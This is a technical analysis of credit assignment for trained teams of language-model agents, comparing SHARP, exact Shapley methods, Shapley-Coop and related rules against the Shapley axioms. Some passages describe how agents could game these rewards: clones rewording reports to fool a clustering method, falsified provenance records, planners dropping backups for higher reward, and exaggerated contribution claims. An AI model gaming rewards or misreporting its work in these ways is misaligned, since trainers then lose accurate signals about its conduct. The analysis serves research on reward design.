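Bara designed the wording to mislead the clustering method, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort. But agents in training would have an incentive to mislead it too. If the trainer groups agents whose reports are worded alike, clones that phrase their work differently will earn more. Two honest agents that independently reach the same answer in similar words would share one group's credit.

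Records of where each report came from are better evidence, but agents may falsify them, and two reports with different recorded sources may both depend on a third source that nobody recorded.

### When the trainer starts and logs every agent

A trainer who starts every agent, or logs every sub-agent that an orchestrator starts, doesn't have to infer ownership from similarity. The log can show which model runs each agent, who started it and where its reward goes. This resembles the experiment's true-owner row, where a clean split gained nothing.

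That row is only indirect evidence about agent teams. Burnat and Davidson scripted the data providers' attacks, so the attackers did not learn from their rewards. Bara did not train agents or vary how many an orchestrator started. A direct test would train the same orchestrator twice, once with credit for separate agents and once with credit for groups, and compare how many sub-agents it learned to start.

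The trainer also has to decide which agents to group as one player. Agents whose rewards go to the same learner should be grouped, even if they have different roles and prompts. If a single model plays every role, the whole team counts as one player, and its credit is the team's result. Extra names then bring no extra reward, but the trainer still needs some way to divide the credit among the roles.

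Grouping agents by who started them can leave a worker with no credit once it has been copied. Suppose an orchestrator and a separately trained worker are both necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The orchestrator then starts a sub-agent with a copy of the worker's instructions. If the trainer counts all three separately, the orchestrator and its sub-agent together get 5/6. If the trainer groups those two, the pair can do the task without the original worker, which becomes a null player, and the pair gets all the credit. The trainer could instead group the copy with the original worker and give that group's credit to the original worker, which would restore the equal split. This requires a record of where the sub-agent's instructions came from as well as who started it.

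## Credit rules in trained agent teams: which axioms survive in practice

A trainer who knows where each agent came from can identify the players but still has to compute their credits. Several systems whose papers cite the Shapley value compute something else, so its axioms hold only in part.

This kind of credit assignment predates language-model agents. Zhang writes that COMA, an earlier multi-agent method, compared the team's return with the return expected if one agent's action varied. Later methods used Shapley Q-values, which are Shapley values computed from predicted returns.

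### What SHARP pays each agent

*Who Deserves the Reward?* introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and its workers. The planner divides a question into subtasks and gives each one to a worker, which can search the web or run code. A single language model plays all the roles with different prompts. Each agent's reward is

0.9 × accuracy + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool score.

Every agent receives the same accuracy score, which is 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The tool score measures how many of the agent's own tool calls were valid. A worker's marginal credit is the run's accuracy minus the accuracy after the trainer masks that worker's output. The planner's marginal credit is a constant λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

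A worker's marginal credit is therefore leave-one-out credit, although Zhang's survey lists SHARP as a method that samples Shapley values.

The table gives the rewards for a successful run with a planner and two workers, taking λ as 1 and ignoring the tool score. The Shapley values are in brackets.

| What the task needs | Planner | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and both workers | 1.8 (1/3) | 1.8 (1/3) | 1.8 (1/3) | 5.4 (1) |
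| Planner and either worker | 0.9 (2/3) | 0.9 (1/6) | 0.9 (1/6) | 2.7 (1) |
| Planner and worker 1 | 1.35 (1/2) | 1.8 (1/2) | 0.9 (0) | 4.05 (1) |

SHARP's reward fails the efficiency axiom, since the team earns 1 in every row but the agents' rewards add up to between 2.7 and 5.4. It also fails the null-player axiom, because worker 2 contributes nothing in the last row but still gets 0.9 from the shared accuracy term. It fails symmetry in the same row, where the planner and worker 1 are interchangeable but get different rewards.

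The planner's reward also fails strong monotonicity. The planner adds value only when both workers are present in the first row, but needs just one of them in the second, so it contributes at least as much to every coalition in the second row as in the first. Its Shapley value doubles, but its SHARP reward falls by half.

One advantage of averaging the workers' credits is that SHARP gives the planner no incentive to start useless sub-agents, whereas Kimi's bonus for parallel work does. If the planner starts an idle worker alongside a necessary one, the average falls and the planner's reward drops from 1.8 to 1.35. If it splits a necessary job into two necessary parts, its reward stays at 1.8, whereas summing the credits would double its marginal credit.

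### A derivation: SHARP can reward fragile plans

Leave-one-out credit gives nothing to an agent that serves only as a full backup for another, and in SHARP this affects the planner too. For example, suppose a planner needs a piece of information and has two workers, each of which succeeds 80% of the time. It can ask both for all of it, so that one success is enough, or ask each for a different half, so that both must succeed.

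| Plan | Team's success rate | Average reward from accuracy | Average reward from marginal credit | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers look for everything | 96% | 0.864 | 0.144 | 1.008 |
| Each worker looks for half | 64% | 0.576 | 0.576 | 1.152 |

With the first plan, a worker gets marginal credit only when it succeeds and the other worker fails, which happens 16% of the time. With the second plan, both workers get marginal credit whenever the team succeeds. Each worker's average reward is the same as the planner's, so all three agents get more reward from the second plan, even though it fails nine times as often as the first.

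The accuracy term alone would give the first plan the higher reward. The other plan earns more when the weight on the planner's marginal credit, including λ, is more than two thirds of the weight on accuracy. In SHARP, the two weights are equal if λ is 1.

This conclusion is derived from the reward formula, and SHARP does not report whether its planner stopped using backups. One could test this by making one worker fail at random after training and comparing the drop in accuracy with that of a team trained on accuracy alone.

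### What SHARP's experiments found

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions. They then tested it on MuSiQue and three other benchmarks. The strongest baseline was MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but gives them only a shared reward.

| Benchmark | SHARP | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.76 | 47.00 |
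| GAIA-text | 33.70 | 31.65 |
| WebWalkerQA | 8.50 | 7.47 |
| FRAMES | 37.29 | 37.10 |
| Average | 32.56 | 30.81 |

The abstract reports gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other multi-agent systems. These are relative improvements over the average of several baselines, some of them untrained. The relative improvement over MATPO alone is 5.7%.

SHARP's biggest gain was 3.76 points on MuSiQue, or seven or eight of the 200 test questions. The standard error for a score near 50% on 200 questions is about 3.5 points, so this gain is only moderate evidence. However, SHARP came first on all four benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, it averaged 25.67 against 22.72 for AceSearcher, another trained system, but scored lower than AceSearcher on FRAMES.

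In the ablations on MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 47.00 to 47.60 with marginal credit for the planner alone, to 48.00 with marginal credit for the workers alone, and to 50.76 with both. Because the two terms are complements, leave-one-out credit would attribute 2.76 points to the planner's term and 3.16 to the workers' term, a sum of 5.92, which exceeds the total gain of 3.76. Their Shapley values are 1.68 and 2.08, which sum to the total gain.

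The ablations show that adding marginal credit helped in this setting. The researchers did not compare leave-one-out credit with exact Shapley values, so the results do not show that any Shapley axiom helped.

SHARP also reduced the share of harmful sub-agents (those with negative marginal credit) from 5.48% to 4.40% and raised the share of useful ones (those with positive credit) from 11.03% to 12.96%. Training rewards marginal credit directly, so the rise is weak evidence of better teamwork. A sub-agent can become useful by this measure because it does better work, but also because the planner removes its backups. More than 82% of sub-agents still had zero credit, so the marginal term provided no feedback on their own work.

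One of the paper's case studies shows how an evaluator can mislabel good work. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that formal parties did not exist at the time, and the team answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", although that party emerged only in the 1790s. The paper classes the worker as harmful, so the evaluator must have accepted "Democratic-Republican" and rejected the answer based on the worker's report.

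### Exact Shapley credit without experiments

Yang et al. propose real Shapley values, computed over all coalitions or estimated from random orders of arrival. They present no experiments, but argue from the axioms that Shapley credit prevents free-riding and credit inflation. The examples of cloning and disabled colleagues contradict these claims.

Shapley values add up to the team's score only if v(∅) is zero, because their sum is v(N) − v(∅), where v(N) is the full team's score. Yang and colleagues define v(∅) as the score when baseline policies replace all the agents. This is probably zero if the baselines do nothing, but Yang and colleagues also allow a frozen reference model as a baseline. If a team of frozen models scores 0.6 and the trained team scores 0.9, the credits add up to 0.3 rather than 0.9. That may be a sensible measure of what training added.

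Yang and colleagues' judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1, and a message with an above-average label gets more than an equal share of the agent's credit. For example, if an agent has a credit of 0.6 and sends one message of each kind, the messages could receive 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. These shares add up to the agent's credit, but an optional step that rescales each run's largest message reward to a target would change the total.

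A more serious problem is that the method uses Shapley values only for successful runs. Imagine two agents that have no effect on the result, in a team that succeeds half the time by luck. In the runs the trainer keeps, v(N) is always 1, while reruns with one or both agents replaced still succeed half the time. Each agent's average credit is therefore

½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25,

although both are null players. Averaging over failed runs as well would bring this to zero. Yang and colleagues freeze the random seeds in their replays, which removes the error only if replacing an agent leaves the rest of the run unchanged.

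Yang and colleagues don't use Shapley values for failed runs because they think credits that add up to zero would make it unclear who was responsible. But Shapley values can show which agent caused a failure. If a solver would have succeeded alone and a second agent overwrote its answer, the solver gets 0.5 and the second agent gets −0.5. For failed runs, Yang and colleagues instead look for the first message that put the team off track and train the agent to prefer a better one. This could give more specific feedback, and it lets them reward later attempts to fix the mistake.

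### Agents that bargain over their shares

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets language-model agents negotiate payments instead of having a trainer assign them. In its Escape Room game, one agent must pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that the other can go through a door and gain 10. Without a payment, neither agent has a reason to pull the lever. The Shapley value gives each agent half of the surplus of 9, so the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5.

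After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and use these estimates to negotiate. The formula for the estimates uses an agent's contribution to the full team in place of its contribution to every smaller coalition. Because the Shapley weights add up to 1, the result is leave-one-out credit. In the Escape Room, each agent could then claim the whole surplus of 9, for a total of 18, and the agents would have to resolve the conflict by bargaining.

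Hua and colleagues tested the full procedure and simpler versions of it. Agents without negotiation consistently failed the Escape Room, and agents with ordinary negotiation succeeded only sometimes. Agents that reasoned about payments only before acting cooperated, but the first to reach an agreement could get a disproportionate share, so this version did not reliably treat equal contributors equally. The full procedure produced payoffs close to the intended split.

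In a second game, four heroes fight a monster. A hero earns 2 points for attacking but 0.5 for healing or drawing the monster's attention. With the full procedure, the heroes shared the protective work more evenly and performed better than with ordinary negotiation.

The third test simulated a software company and compared each role's share of the reward with a range based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Most shares were inside the range or within 6 percentage points of it, but for one program the chief technology officer received 25% when the range was 5.0% to 11.7%. The comparison is also weak evidence about Shapley values, because counting a role's outputs does not measure what the team could have done without that role.

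Hua and colleagues showed that bargaining can help prompted models cooperate on a given task. They did not train the models, so their results don't show what models would learn if the bargained shares became rewards. Such training might teach models to exaggerate their contributions.

### Other credit rules for language-model teams

Several recent methods apply cooperative game theory to players that are not agents. *SCAR* (2025) divides a reward among pieces of text using an approximation based on Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players in predefined groups. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) divides the reward among several attempts at the same question. If two attempts follow the same reasoning path, the Shapley value splits the credit between them, while leave-one-out credit gives both nothing. *ShapE-GRPO* does something similar for candidate answers.

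Others start from Shapley values for agents and then modify them. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) mixes Shapley credit with equal weights, applies a multiplier and sometimes gives all the credit to the best agent. The equal weights alone break the null-player axiom. *MARS-RA* (2026) has a model compare agents in pairs and turns the comparisons into scores. Under ideal assumptions, these scores match the Shapley values up to an added constant. However, a constant of 0.1 would give a null agent a score of 0.1 and raise the total for ten agents by 1.

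Wang and colleagues impose the axioms on a network's predictions of each agent's value instead of measuring coalitions. Their Shapley Machines enforce efficiency, symmetry and linearity, while their Banzhaf Machines drop efficiency. In simulated games with agents that were not language models, both improved on standard algorithms, and dropping an axiom sometimes improved performance further.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses counterfactual credit to improve prompts. It replays a task with and without a request for information, and credits the request if the benefit exceeds the agents' private costs. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) lets six prompted agents choose their partners and splits each group's worth equally. It checks whether any single agent would prefer to switch groups. This is a weaker requirement than the core, which requires that no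 group of agents would gain by breaking away together.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no core-based training of language-model agents; the nucleolus experiments used video games and similar environments. It also found no experiments testing whether agents trained on Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out credit learned to clone themselves, collude or weaken their colleagues. SHARP comes close to such an experiment because its planner can choose how many workers to start, but its developers did not test for these behaviours.

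### How measurement changes the axioms

A trainer has to decide what it means for an agent to be absent. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on teams of four to six agents, small enough to run every coalition. The methods were removing an agent, replacing its model, improving its prompt, and asking another language model to judge what would have happened without the agent.

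The judge was cheaper but unreliable. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed. More capable judges were not consistently better. A judge that overestimates how well the team does without an agent gives that agent too little leave-one-out credit, so essential agents can look replaceable.

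Removing an orchestrator may stop the team from running at all. Scoring such a team as zero gives the orchestrator credit for keeping the system running, however good or bad its decisions are. Replacing the orchestrator's model with another keeps the system running but measures only the difference between the two models. Lu and colleagues found that in centralised teams, credit was spread much more evenly when they replaced models than when they removed agents.

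In the same study, leave-one-out credit identified key agents as well as rules that use many coalitions, which took 2.2 to 11.9 times as much computation. This supports using SHARP's shortcut to find bottlenecks, but not to reward backup agents.

If the trainer estimates credit by drawing random orders of arrival and measuring each coalition once per order, the contributions in each order add up to exactly v(N) − v(∅). Efficiency therefore holds even with a single order, but symmetry does not. When either of two workers can do a task worth 1, the first to arrive gets 1 and the second gets 0. After 100 random orders, each worker's credit still has a standard error of 0.05 around the correct value of 0.5.

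SHARP tested a variant that saves computation by measuring only some workers and giving the rest a marginal credit of zero. Two equally necessary workers could then get credits of 1 and 0. Compared with measuring no workers, measuring all of them raised training time per batch from about 684 to 1,345 seconds, but it accounted for the whole rise in MuSiQue accuracy from 47.00 to 50.76. The trained team also used fewer tokens (units of text) per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

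Much of the interest in such shortcuts comes from the need to reduce compute. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rerunning altered teams as compute-intensive and unstable, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tries to build its comparisons from runs the trainer already has.

### How normalisation changes them again

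SHARP samples eight runs per question and normalises each agent's rewards separately over those runs. Each agent's normalised rewards average zero, so they cannot add up to the team's result, as the efficiency axiom requires. A smaller example with four runs shows that the other axioms fail too.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent A after normalisation | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
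| Agent B's credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B after normalisation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The agents have equal credit in run 1, but A's training signal is three times as strong as B's. If A improves in run 2 and also earns 1 there, its signal for run 1 falls from 1.73 to 1, although run 1 has not changed. This violates strong monotonicity. Null agents can also get a non-zero signal when a shared reward or measurement error makes their rewards vary.

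Normalising each agent's rewards separately can make training more stable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes how a common average can destabilise training when agents have different ranges of rewards. If a planner usually earns 1.5 and a worker 0.9, a common average makes even the worker's good runs look bad. A method that normalises each agent separately, which Zhang identifies as Dr. MAS, trained stably where the standard approach diverged and improved results on mathematics tasks by 5.6%.

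Normalising each agent's rewards separately preserves the ranking of that agent's own runs. It discards most of the information about how much reward one agent received compared with another, which efficiency and symmetry govern. The fragile plan in the SHARP example would still have an advantage, because the planner's average reward is higher for that plan than for the safer one.

### When the set of agents changes

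Zhang lists Shapley credit for a changing set of agents as an open problem, since the axioms assume a fixed set of players.

The first difficulty is defining what a coalition would have done. Suppose an orchestrator starts worker A, which completes a task worth 1. If the trainer removes A and keeps the orchestrator's other decisions fixed, the team fails, so A's leave-one-out credit is 1. But if the orchestrator can react, it might start worker B, which succeeds 90% of the time. A's credit is then 0.1, and it depends on an agent that did not exist in the actual run.

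Treating every agent the orchestrator could have started as a player would make the list of players fixed. Agents it never starts would be null players and get zero credit. This still gives no credit for a good decision not to start an agent, and Zhang found no method that does.

Logs of past runs are a poor way to measure a helper's contribution, because the orchestrator may start a helper only on hard tasks. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks alone and 50% of hard tasks with a helper. The helper seems to lower the success rate by 40 points, but if the orchestrator would have succeeded on only 20% of the hard tasks alone, the helper raises the rate on those tasks by 30 points. To measure this effect, the trainer has to try both choices from the same point in a run, and repeat this for each decision it evaluates.

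*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes predicting each agent's Shapley value, net of its running cost, before deciding whether to contact it. Completed tasks provide data to improve the predictions. If an agent's prediction is unfairly low, the system might never contact that agent and so never get the data to correct the prediction, unless it sometimes tries agents with low predictions.

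Normalising rewards across runs is another obstacle. If only one of eight runs has a fourth worker, the average reward for fourth workers is that worker's own reward, so its training signal is zero whatever it did. If two runs have a fourth worker, the better one gets +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differed by 0.01 or by 1.

Zhang also warns of double counting when a trainer gives credit at several levels. SHARP already double counts when a planner and one worker are both necessary, because the worker's contribution raises both its own marginal credit and the planner's, and both also receive the shared accuracy reward. With λ at 1, a result worth 1 produces rewards totaling 3.6 before the tool scores. Zhang found no method that divides the team's reward exactly among such levels.

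### Methods and axioms

The table describes each rule with a fixed set of agents and without measurement error.

| Reward | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Strong monotonicity | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP, workers' marginal credit alone | No | Yes, if every worker is measured | Yes | Yes | Only as part of the full reward |
| SHARP, full reward | No | No | No | No | Accuracy, token use and shares of useful and harmful workers |
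| SHARP, after normalisation | No | No | No | No | The same experiments, which used normalised rewards |
| Yang and colleagues, exact Shapley value | Yes, if the baseline team scores 0 | Yes | Yes, but not on average if reruns are random and only successes count | Yes | Nothing |
| Shapley-Coop, formula for contributions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as an input to bargaining between prompted agents |
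| Shapley-Coop, bargained shares | Yes, if agents divide the whole result | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Cooperation and shares among prompted agents |
| Shapley Machines | Imposed on predictions | Imposed on predictions | Built into the model of the game | Only if the predictions match Shapley values | Simulated games with randomly drawn teams |
| Banzhaf Machines | No | Imposed on predictions | Built into the model of the game | Only if the predictions match Banzhaf values | Simulated games with randomly drawn teams |
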